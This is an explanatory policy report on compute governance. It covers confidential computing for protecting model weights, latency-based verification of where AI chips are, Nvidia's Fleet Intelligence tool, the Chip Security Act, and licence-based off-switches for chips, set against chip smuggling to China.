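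Some attacks need no physical access. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 attack on AMD's SEV-SNP, as the first to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering using software alone. Two other attacks affected Intel's TDX in 2024, and another, HyperTheft, extracted model weights from a TEE that year. In 2025, Google found a flaw that let an attacker load malicious low-level code onto AMD processors. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise operators to watch for newly published flaws and install updates promptly. For SL5, they cite RAND's recommendation that developers employ experts to look for undiscovered flaws.

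### Which attackers it stops

Confidential computing is most useful against someone who controls the server's ordinary software but has no physical access to the machine. This includes a criminal who has broken in over the network, a cloud administrator working remotely and another customer on the same server. If any of them takes over the operating system, they can copy the weights from memory unless the model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE). In that case, they also need a flaw in the TEE or in the approved software inside it. Researchers have repeatedly found such flaws, but an attacker needs one that the operator hasn't fixed.

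The technique protects much less against a data-centre technician or a spy who can open the server. RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 include a TEE that resists physical attacks, so the Intel and AMD products do not meet them on their own. The developer also needs guards, cameras and perhaps a tamper-resistant enclosure around the server.

A TEE also can't protect the weights from a thief who takes over the approved program, so upload limits and inference verification are still necessary. Everyone involved has to trust the chipmakers, because a stolen signing key could make a false attestation look genuine.

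In compute governance, the chip's owner has the physical access that TEE.fail requires. An owner who extracts the attestation keys could run one program and report another. A regulator therefore can't rely on attestation from these CPUs unless something else keeps the owner from tampering with the server.

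## Verifying where a chip is

A location check needs less from a chip than confidential computing does. The chip only has to prove its identity by signing a message with a key that no other chip has. A server at a known location can then use the response time to calculate the maximum distance to the chip.

The main purpose of verifying a chip's location is to enforce export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that enforces them, has few resources for tracking chips abroad. With a trustworthy location check, BIS would at least know which buyers to investigate.

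### How a delay limits the distance

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method with the help of Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It relies on "landmark servers", whose locations the verifier knows and trusts:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its own key and sends it back.
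3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore means that the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km.

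Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur and the landmark server is in Singapore, about 300 km away. If the reply takes 12 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,200 km of Singapore. Even Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not in a Chinese data centre.

If someone had moved the chip to Shanghai, about 3,800 km from Singapore, a reply over fibre would take at least 38 milliseconds to arrive. Another computer left in Kuala Lumpur couldn't answer any faster, because it doesn't have the chip's key and would have to forward every challenge to Shanghai and wait for the signature.

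The owner can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a chip can seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. Congestion can also slow replies, and cables rarely run in a straight line. A reply after 40 milliseconds might come from a chip in Shanghai or from one in Kuala Lumpur with a congested connection. The verifier can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, but the method can only prove that a chip is near a server, not that it is far away.

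The measured delay also includes the time the chip takes to sign. If signing takes 20 milliseconds, the distance limit grows by 2,000 km. The verifier could subtract those 20 milliseconds, but only if the owner can't make the chip sign faster.

Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, faster than signals in fibre. If the chip's owner might have built a special radio link, a 10-millisecond reply proves only that the chip is within 1,500 km. The 12-millisecond reply from Kuala Lumpur would still rule out China, because it would put the chip within 1,800 km, which is less than the distance to Hainan.

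Chips near a border are harder to check. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server in Hanoi would need a reply from the chip within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out that it had been moved across the border. Several servers in different directions can help, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

### What the check needs

The chip's key must stay inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this the main security issue, because anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. They were considering treaties between states, where the chip's owner may have a government's resources, and thought remote location checks would probably require better tamper protection. The check could run on newly made AI chips or on a second processor added beside existing chips.

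The chip also needs an internet connection. Some owners have good reasons to keep their most sensitive computers offline, and those chips would need another kind of check. A smuggler can also disconnect chips. Those chips would fail the check but keep working, since a chip doesn't need a landmark server to train or run a model.

The servers are cheap. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers near major data centres, at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Updating the chips' firmware might cost less than $1 million. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 used servers from Google's cloud, which suggests the verifier could rent existing machines.

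Accuracy is less well documented. Transformer calls the H100 demonstration successful but gives no error in kilometres. Nvidia's own version is about as accurate as IP geolocation, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. IP geolocation looks up an internet address in a database and usually gets the country right, though often not the city. That would be enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China if the owner cooperates. A field test for export enforcement would also have to include owners who try to deceive the verifier, and measure how often honest owners fail the check because of a slow connection.

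### GPS, inspections and sworn declarations

The alternatives fail in different ways.

| Method | What the verifier gets | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Reply delay | A maximum distance, as often as the verifier wants one | Needs a protected key and a connection; a slow reply proves little |
| GPS | Coordinates calculated from satellite signals | The signals don't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake |
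| Physical inspection | A count of the chips in a building on one day | Needs access and staff; the owner can move the chips afterwards |
| Sworn declaration | The owner's word | Works only if the authorities can detect and punish a lie |

Governments could start inspections immediately. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none are removed. However, in an alleged smuggling scheme that US prosecutors described in 2026, the accused showed inspectors dummy server cases and then shipped the real servers onward. A remote check would have exposed the dummies, because an empty case cannot sign a nonce.

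The two methods work better together. An inspector or the factory can record which chips exist and where they start, and remote checks can then show whether they stay there. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips this way over searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many small sites.

Remote checks may also cost less than inspections or sworn declarations. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, reached that conclusion in September 2026, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site summarising an MIT Technology Review article. The IAPS figures make this plausible, since one landmark server can check thousands of chips a day, whereas inspectors have to travel to every site.

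### How many chips reach China illegally

Smugglers usually exploit a legal first sale. Grunewald told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips, relabels them and ships them to China, after which the shell company disappears. A shipment can be a handful of chips or 10,000, ready to go into a data centre.

Transformer, TRT World and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* report the following figures.

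| Source of the figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Times investigation, 2025 | $1 billion | Nvidia chips that reached China in three months |
| US charges against smuggling rings, 2025 | Over $160 million | Processors they allegedly tried to smuggle |
| C4ADS, a research non-profit | $13.4 million | Nvidia chips traced along regional trade routes, 2022 to 2025 |
| C4ADS | $4.6 billion | Hardware purchases linked to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore |
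| US charges against people linked to the server maker Super Micro, 2026 | About $2.5 billion | Servers they allegedly diverted to China |

These amounts may overlap, so adding them up would be misleading. The Megaspeed figure covers what the company bought, and nobody has proved in court that it smuggled any of those goods. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The C4ADS trade-route figure counts only what researchers could trace and is probably far below the true total. The evidence indicates that the trade is worth billions of dollars, but it doesn't support a precise estimate.

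Nvidia's position on chip smuggling has changed. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. In October 2026 the company told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found so far was insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. On 3 December, at a Senate Banking Committee hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a complicated supply chain and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any, as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports.

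Huang told the senators that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. Nvidia had stopped selling to the company after some of its inspections were blocked. Tom's Hardware had earlier quoted Huang as saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips Megaspeed deployed. Even a correct count could not show where the chips went afterwards.

Whether the diversion is insignificant depends on what it is compared with. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* puts Nvidia's legal sales of less advanced chips to China at $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026. If the charges in the Super Micro case are true, that one scheme moved hardware worth slightly more.

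### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence measures

Nvidia already sells its chips with optional software that could help to locate them. TRT World reported in December 2025 that the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia presented it as a way for data centres to monitor the health of their chips. Customers would install it themselves, and it could read data but not change how a chip worked.

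The tool, called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 and is free. A small program called an agent runs on each server and sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia operates. According to Nvidia, it covers three kinds of information:

- **Operation:** power use, temperature, workload, errors and the state of the links between chips.
- **Inventory:** which machines and chips the customer has enrolled.
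- **Integrity:** a signed attestation from each chip, which Nvidia checks.

Attestation works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper chips such as the H100 but cannot confirm their identity in this way. Smugglers have dealt heavily in Hopper chips, and many of those are still in use.

How the tool establishes location is less clear. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, a newly enrolled machine appears without a location, and the operator assigns it to a "compute zone" such as a data centre, state or country. The guide does not mention measuring delay. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes show that the later version 1.9 has separate data fields for location and compute zone location, so the tool may now do more than repeat the operator's label. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud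 esteri* (2026) reports that when Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some customers in November 2026, the company did not say how it would verify locations during audits.

This matters for the audits because the tool can produce signed inventory reports for regulators, according to Nvidia's *Reports* page. If the operator supplied the location in a report, the signature certifies only that the operator made that claim.

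### Whether an owner can switch it off

The owner can switch Fleet Intelligence off. By default, its agent reports the inventory every hour and requests an attestation once a day, but Nvidia's *Configuration* page lists settings that disable either one, and a mode in which the agent saves its data to local files without sending them. An owner can also choose not to install the agent on some servers. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the tool was unlikely to do much against smuggling while it was optional.

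Nvidia has since made enrolment compulsory for some customers. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that gives them preferred access to its chips. Even then, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer, according to Tom's Hardware.

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's hearing, Nvidia announced a broader requirement. Neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where those chips are. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a small share of Nvidia's chips, since the company says its own cloud service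 alone runs hundreds of thousands.

When enrolment is compulsory, Nvidia can treat missing reports as a warning sign. If 800 of 5,000 chips stop sending their daily reports, Nvidia knows within a day that it has to ask questions. The system's effectiveness depends on what happens to customers who give no good answer. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties. TecnoAndroid adds that Nvidia gave no start date. The requirement also doesn't obviously cover the shell companies and resellers that smugglers prefer, because they are not neoclouds.

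### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress would require such checks by law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a matching bill in the House. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification for advanced chips.

According to Eastland, the act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to be able to prevent the chips from being diverted to countries such as China. The act would allow three methods, according to Infobae: inspections, sworn declarations and chips that signal their own location. The last is the hardest to evade, according to MIT Technology Review.

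Letting companies choose makes the act easier to comply with but weaker. A chipmaker might satisfy it with sworn declarations from its customers, which a shell company would readily sign. Fleet Intelligence might qualify as inventory monitoring, even if the operator supplies the locations. The act's strength would therefore depend largely on how the Commerce Department writes the detailed rules.

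By early December 2026 the act was close to becoming law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Its path through the two chambers had been uneven:

- **Senate:** The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate's version of the defence bill already included the act and two related bills. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, described a related export ban as still a proposed amendment on 23 November.
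- **House:** The defence bill that the House had passed contained no comparable export provisions, according to Kasanmascheff.
- **Negotiations on a joint text:** House and Senate leaders agreed to attach all three bills. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang.

Eastland's account of the negotiations comes from unnamed people familiar with them, who said the bills had changed very little. Congress had not yet released the final text, so neither chamber had voted on it. The act's chances are good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. A year earlier, however, Nvidia had led lobbying that got a different chip-export measure removed from the same annual bill.

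### Whether the requirements are feasible

The chip industry has opposed the act from the start. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and other groups called the act's tracking requirements burdensome and asked for a full technical review before Congress legislated. In March 2026 the SIA, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote that the requirements were new, untested and potentially infeasible.

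Foster says that Nvidia was more positive in private. He told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives said in technical discussions that of course they could do it, but never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account, which needs independent support because Foster sponsors the bill and has an interest in it seeming practical.

Nvidia's products suggest that location checks on cooperative customers are feasible. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, told Transformer that according to Nvidia's own documents, the chips already contain the key that a location check needs. With Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia can also collect signed data from chips around the world.

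The H100 demonstration and Fleet Intelligence don't show that a chip's key would survive an attack by the chip's owner, so the SIA's description of the technology as untested is fair in this respect. Estimates of the time needed vary so much because basic location checks take less work than checks that withstand a dishonest owner. The act as introduced gave companies 180 days. IAPS thought that using existing features could take as little as six months, while critics noted that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. An early version could run as a software update, and later chips could add stronger protection.

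### Whether foreign customers would accept it

China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors that give the United States access to Chinese systems. Nvidia denies that its chips have backdoors or kill switches. A delay-based check doesn't need a backdoor or a kill switch, and it can show roughly how far away a chip is without revealing its exact position or the data it processes.

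Customers may still object, and they have more grounds to object to Fleet Intelligence than to a location check alone, because its agent also sends Nvidia data about workloads and power use. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects, but Nvidia still controls the cloud service that receives the data.

The chip industry fears that buyers will switch to suppliers such as China's Huawei if American chips come with monitoring. According to Transformer, Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale in 2025, which limits the risk for now. A check that reveals only which country a chip is in would give buyers less reason to switch than a full record of how they use their chips.

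### What happens after a failed check

Even a perfect location check would not stop a smuggled chip from working, because the act would let the authorities locate chips but not disable them. Nvidia can refuse further sales, and prosecutors can charge the people involved. These penalties should deter an established cloud company that needs new chips every year, but they matter much less to a shell company that plans to disappear after one delivery.

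Detecting diversion quickly therefore matters. Daily checks could expose it while the seller can still cancel undelivered orders, whereas an inspection months later might find an empty building. With daily checks, a smuggler would also have to set up a new company for each delivery, and unexplained losses in a country would make its resellers look suspicious.

A location check also does not identify who uses a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia without importing any hardware, and every chip it uses will pass the check. The Commerce Department addressed this separately with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Kasanmascheff, it requires licences for certain shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in countries including China. Enforcing the rule requires knowing who a data centre's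 customers are.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) raises a broader objection about the value of export controls. Developers can make up for missing chips with more efficient methods, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has done, so better enforcement may slow China's progress less than Congress hopes. Chatham House still expects export controls to remain a key tool and recommends combining them with limits on large training runs and on access to models through the cloud.

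Foster plans to go beyond location checks by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before it could connect.

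## Licences without which a chip stops working

An operating licence could stop a smuggled chip, whereas a location check can only detect one. The licence is a signed permission, and the chip stops calculating when it expires. The regulator can therefore disable the chip by withholding the next licence, without having to find it.

### Why the permission expires

An "off" signal would have to reach the chip, and a smuggler can block it by unplugging the network cable or putting the server in a shielded room. The authorities may also not know which country the server is in. Licensing therefore makes the chip stop by default unless it keeps receiving licences, so a smuggler who disconnects it also stops the licences from arriving. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the pedal that a train driver has to keep pressing to keep the train moving.

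If a chip receives a licence every Monday for one week of running time and thieves steal the chip on Wednesday, they can use it for about five more days. Owners don't need a permanent connection, because a licence is a small file that someone can carry into an isolated data centre on a drive. This is why RAND calls its version offline licensing.

The regulator still has to learn that a chip is missing. A company in Malaysia that secretly ships its chips to China could keep applying for licences and forward the licences there. CNAS expected that on-chip controls would need some form of inspection and a way to track who owns data-centre chips. Regulators could also require a location check before renewing a licence. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists offline licensing as a possible way to enforce export rules about where a chip is or who uses it.

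### The proposals of January 2024

Two Washington-oriented reports introduced the idea within ten days of each other. In the first, written for CNAS, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers compared operating licences to the product keys that unlock commercial software. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, and could decline to do so if the owner had obtained the chip in breach of export rules or refused to take part in a check required by law.

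The researchers proposed starting with firmware updates for chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling. Later chips would be tamper-evident, so that inspectors could see signs of interference, and eventually tamper-proof. They estimated that this would take leading firms between 18 months and four years.

The second report, RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, analysed two ways to limit the use of American-designed chips: offline licensing and the fixed set, which restricts fast links between chips. Its subtitle refers to "technical solutions" that would exempt chips from export controls. If the regulator could let a chip expire, selling it abroad would carry less risk.

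The CNAS researchers proposed a similar bargain, in which the Commerce Department would promise chipmakers access to export markets in return for agreed security features. In December 2024 CNAS again proposed that exported hardware with such features be exempt from new restrictions. Chipmakers had a good deal to gain, since China brought Nvidia $17 billion, or 13% of its sales, in the financial year that ended in January 2025, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025).

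### A licence in firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out the simplest version he could, for chips that companies had already sold. His licence is a file containing the chip's identity number, the licence's own number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that set a processor's pace. The regulator signs the file. After secure boot, the chip goes through these steps:

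1. It looks for a licence in its memory and does no calculations until it has a valid one.
2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, that its number is higher than that of any licence used before, and that the allowance makes sense. It also checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
3. It records the licence number as used and adds the allowance to a counter.
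4. It counts down as the clock ticks. At zero it halts and returns to the first step.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At a little under 2 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, that lasts about a week.

He chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they are easy to convert into running time. But a chip uses up its allowance at the same rate whatever it is calculating, so the regulator cannot permit inference while forbidding training.

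The chip must record used licences in memory that its owner can't rewrite, or the owner could reuse a single licence for ever. Microscopic fuses could store this record, but Petrie guessed that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence uses one of 100 fuses and the chip has to last five years, the average licence must cover about 18 days. Restarting a chip also ends its current licence early, so a data centre that restarts its chips often would use up the fuses faster.

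Alternatively, the chip can generate a random request at start-up and wait for the regulator to sign it. This method needs no permanent record, but the chip cannot use licences stored in advance.

Owners might also go back to old firmware that lacks the licence check. Many chips prevent this with a minimum version number that can only go up. However, these chips will run any signed release above their minimum, so one faulty release could permanently unlock every chip last updated before it. Petrie recommended thorough testing before each release and rewards for researchers who report flaws.

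Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, though he stressed that he lacked details of the chips. In the best case, new and existing chips could have the system within a year. He inferred from Nvidia's product documents that the H100 has the essential parts, but he couldn't tell how much protected memory was free.

Owners of existing chips would have to install the update. Petrie suggested making installation a condition of the warranty, or of easy approval for future purchases. This could work for an established cloud company, but someone who already has smuggled chips would have little reason to install an update that could disable them.

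Nobody appears to have built the system since. Ansari's 2026 review still listed operating licences for whole AI chips among the mechanisms without a working prototype, so Petrie's estimates of three and six months remain untested.

Scher and Thiergart judged that firmware licences were very unlikely to withstand attack by a state unless the parties combined them with other measures, such as cameras in the data centre. Petrie acknowledged that physical attacks could defeat firmware licences, but hoped that such attacks would be too expensive or unreliable to use on thousands of chips.

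### The precedent of the mining limit

Nvidia has tried to restrict its chips through firmware and drivers before. In 2021 it began slowing down some gaming cards when they mined cryptocurrency, so that more of them would go to gamers. Within weeks Nvidia mistakenly released a driver that removed the limit from the first of these cards, and in May 2022 a mining company offered software that restored the affected cards' full speed.

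Petrie expected licensing to be simpler than a mining limit, because the chip would not have to recognise what kind of work it was doing. A mining limit has to distinguish mining from gaming, which leaves room to disguise mining as gaming. But he worries that firmware licences could fail through a mistaken release like Nvidia's. Nvidia could also tolerate its limit being defeated, whereas a regulator relying on licences to keep chips from another state's weapons programme could not tolerate such a failure.

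### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's second design, which he published in September 2025 as *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moves the check from firmware into the circuits. Thousands of small "security blocks" sit among the chip's ordinary circuits. Each block works independently:

1. When the power comes on, its allowance is zero.
2. It creates a nonce, which the chip's owner passes to the authority that issues licences.
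3. The authority signs a licence for that nonce and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation the block permits. At zero, the block halts the piece of essential logic under its control.

That logic might add two numbers or send data left or right. The task can be trivial as long as the chip cannot calculate correctly without it. If enough blocks halt, the whole chip is useless.

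The blocks take up very little room. Checking a signature requires about 9,000 logic gates, and the random-number generator needs fewer than 100. At four transistors per gate, Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000 transistors per block. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would add

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

A 128-bit nonce makes it practically impossible to reuse an old licence. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches one of 36 × 10¹² earlier ones at about 10⁻²⁵. In a footnote, he calculates that total from 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences a day for five years, but those numbers multiply to only 3.65 × 10¹². The printed total fits 10,000 blocks per chip, though the chance is negligible in both cases.

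With so many blocks, an attacker can no longer win with a single success. Suppose he can disable one block with a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip intact, and has to disable 5,000. If the attempts are independent, his chance of ending up with a working chip is

0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

The attacker would then have to start again on the next chip. Petrie aims to stop unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and is mainly concerned with a secret private project with a budget of about $1 billion. His more ambitious goal is to stop a state that openly works on the chips in its own laboratories.

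In the main design, the chip also holds no secret for its owner to steal. A block needs only the authority's public key, which anyone may read, whereas location checks and attestation fail if the owner extracts the chip's private key.

A random nonce does not reveal which chip it came from, so an owner could submit a smuggled chip's nonces as those of a licensed one. The licensed chip would then have to stand idle, so the authority could still limit how many chips run, but not which ones. Petrie proposes adding some blocks that use a secret key shared with the authority. If each block has its own key, a licence issued for one chip would not work on another.

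Another reason Petrie gives for mixing designs is that a flaw in the signature method would open all identical blocks at once, perhaps with the help of a future quantum computer. The 0.7% above applies only to attacks that someone has to repeat for every block. Some blocks could therefore use different signature methods, and others no cryptography at all. For a block without cryptography, the factory stores 10,000 secret bits in it, and each monthly licence has to reveal 50 of them that the block picks at random. Petrie calculates that after five years an attacker who had seen every licence would still need about a year of guessing, because the block would accept only one guess per second.

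### Licences and upload limits

Licence renewals would conflict with upload limits in secure data centres. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* estimates that a chip has to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces per renewal, and notes that operators of isolated data centres may worry about stolen data leaving the same way. The estimate is low for a chip with 10,000 blocks, which would send out 160 kilobytes at 16 bytes per nonce. Renewing the licences of 100,000 such chips would send 16 GB out of the data centre, far more than an upload cap of 1 GB a day allows.

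The operator could renew less often, or someone could carry the nonces out on a drive. Exempting the nonces from the upload cap would be risky, because random numbers look like encrypted weights. If a thief sent stolen data in place of the nonces, the licences that came back would match no block and the chips would eventually halt, but the thief might already have the data.

### Who holds the signing key

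Even 10,000 blocks offer no protection if someone steals the authority's private key, because the thief could sign any number of licences. If the authority lost the key, every chip that depended on it would stop working permanently.

The firmware version makes it easier to recover from the theft of a private key, because the chipmaker can replace the regulator's public key in an update. In the embedded version, the public key is part of the circuit. This stops anyone from swapping it for their own, but a stolen private key remains valid for the life of the chip. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would not unlock them all. The regulator would keep its keys in hardware security modules, with encrypted backups in several places.

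He also suggests that several regulators should have to sign, for example two-thirds of an approved group. The choice of rule affects theft and loss in opposite ways:

| Signatures required | Keys a thief needs | Lost keys, or refusals, that stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

The last column also matters for political abuse. If the United States alone signs licences, a president could threaten to let an ally's data centres expire during a trade dispute. If any two of three countries must sign, no country can unlock chips or shut them down alone. Requiring all three signatures protects best against theft but worst against blackmail, because each country could then veto the licences for everyone's chips.

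Petrie leaves open who should sign the licences. He mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as options, and thinks chipmakers probably should not decide, because a company might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity.

### What happens in an outage

If a cable fault or cyberattack cuts a data centre off from the licensing authority, its chips keep running only until their licences expire. A hospital that uses an AI system running on those chips could then lose access to it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* therefore proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as emergency routes for delivering new ones.

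A longer licence also gives thieves more time. If chips renew twice a day and each licence is good for five days, an honest data centre can keep running for at least four and a half days without contact, and a stolen chip can run for up to five. Training a large model takes weeks or months, so even a 30-day licence would interrupt many training runs on stolen chips, but chips that already hold a finished model could be used to do a lot of harm in that time.

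Power cuts are a problem for the embedded version. Every block starts at zero when the power returns and needs a licence for a new nonce, so licences saved in advance won't work. If a storm takes out both the electricity and the network, a backup generator would restart the servers but not the AI calculations. The basic firmware version is less affected, since a chip can use the next licence in its memory.

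If the rule applied only to large data-centre chips, as CNAS mainly recommended, the computers on a hospital's desks would be exempt. Services the hospital rents from a cloud company would still be affected, because they run on those chips. To protect these services, the operator would need longer licences or a second data centre that gets its licences through another route.

### The dispute over kill switches

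Nvidia opposes any such mechanism. In August 2025 its chief security officer wrote on the company's blog that building backdoors and kill switches into chips "would be a gift to hackers" (Freedom Bunker, *He Wants This To Go Fast*, 2026).

Unlike a chip with a remote kill switch, a chip that needs an operating licence accepts no command to stop, so a hacker can't shut it down by sending one over the network. However, a hacker who kept the licensing service offline for longer than the licences last could stop a large share of the world's AI chips. Several independent signing sites would make that harder, but Nvidia's warning applies to any system with one central service.

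*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges that design flaws in the blocks could stop legitimate owners from using their chips, and a software update cannot repair a circuit. Petrie replies that chipmakers already control this risk in the many other ready-made blocks they use. That is a fair answer for accidental flaws, but most of those blocks are not designed to stop the chip, so they are a less tempting target for an enemy state.

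Nvidia's technical claims also need some care, because the company has a commercial interest. According to Freedom Bunker, former congressional staff told the news site Semafor that in 2025 Nvidia had called even locating its chips impossible without entirely new technology. That December, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, which can indicate the country a chip is in if the customer cooperates.

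Congress has so far avoided the issue. The draft Chip Security Act prohibited any feature that could disable a chip without due process, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The draft left more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down, to a later study. This ban would not necessarily rule out licences, but a regulator might have to give owners notice and a chance to appeal before refusing a renewal, in which case licences would have to last long enough to allow for both.

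### Whether buyers would go elsewhere

A buyer who can choose between two equally good chips will prefer the one that doesn't need a foreign government's permission every week. CNAS feared that broad export controls would push other countries to remove American companies from their supply chains, and presented on-chip controls as a way to narrow the export controls. A licensed chip might be an improvement for a customer in China who otherwise could not buy the chip at all, but the licence would only add a restriction for a customer in France who can buy it freely today.

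CNAS answered that a few allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips. If they all required licences, buyers could not find an equally good chip that didn't need one. This works only while rivals such as Huawei remain behind, and only if Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan all accept the policy. They would probably ask for a share in signing the licences.

The paperwork is a smaller obstacle. Petrie points out that large companies own most AI chips and could automate much of the reporting. Owners who keep their chips offline could email their requests, since the regulator needs little more than a list of identity numbers.

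### Foster's licensing bill

In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that his planned bill would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for keeping them from starting up without a proper licence under the export controls. Reuters described blocking startup as technically more complex than tracking, and Foster said it was time to begin discussing both with chipmakers.

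In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Foster said he wanted more than location checks because thieves could still steal a whole data centre.

A licensing bill announced in November 2026 and planned for the new year would require each advanced GPU to verify its licence before connecting, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill's text does not appear to be public. None of the four chip bills that The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* described in early December would require an operating licence.

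The rule's effect depends largely on what "connect" means. If a chip needs a licence only to join the internet, a smuggler can keep it offline and use it as before. If it needs one to exchange data with other chips, the rule would stop large training runs but leave single chips working. Foster would also have to decide how long a licence lasts, who signs it and whether the rule covers chips already sold. Firmware, despite its weaknesses, is the only option for those chips.

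## On-chip limits on training and inference

An operating licence turns a whole chip on or off. But a regulator may want to prevent the training of much more powerful AI models while letting people keep using existing ones. Several proposals would therefore let a chip run inference but keep it out of large training runs. They rely on differences in how training and inference use the hardware, especially in how much data the chips exchange.

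### Why training needs fast links

In a large training run, many copies of the model process different text at the same time. Before each new batch, the copies have to average their gradients, the small changes to the weights that each has calculated.

Suppose the model has one trillion weights and the gradient takes up two bytes per weight. Common ways of averaging make each copy send about twice the gradient's size:

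10¹² × 2 bytes × 2 = 4 TB per synchronisation

Over a link of 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s), that takes almost nine hours, but an ordinary training run synchronises every few seconds. A copy of the model that answers questions needs far less bandwidth. If it generates 10,000 tokens per second at four bytes each, it sends 40 kilobytes per second (kB/s), or 0.03% of the link's capacity.

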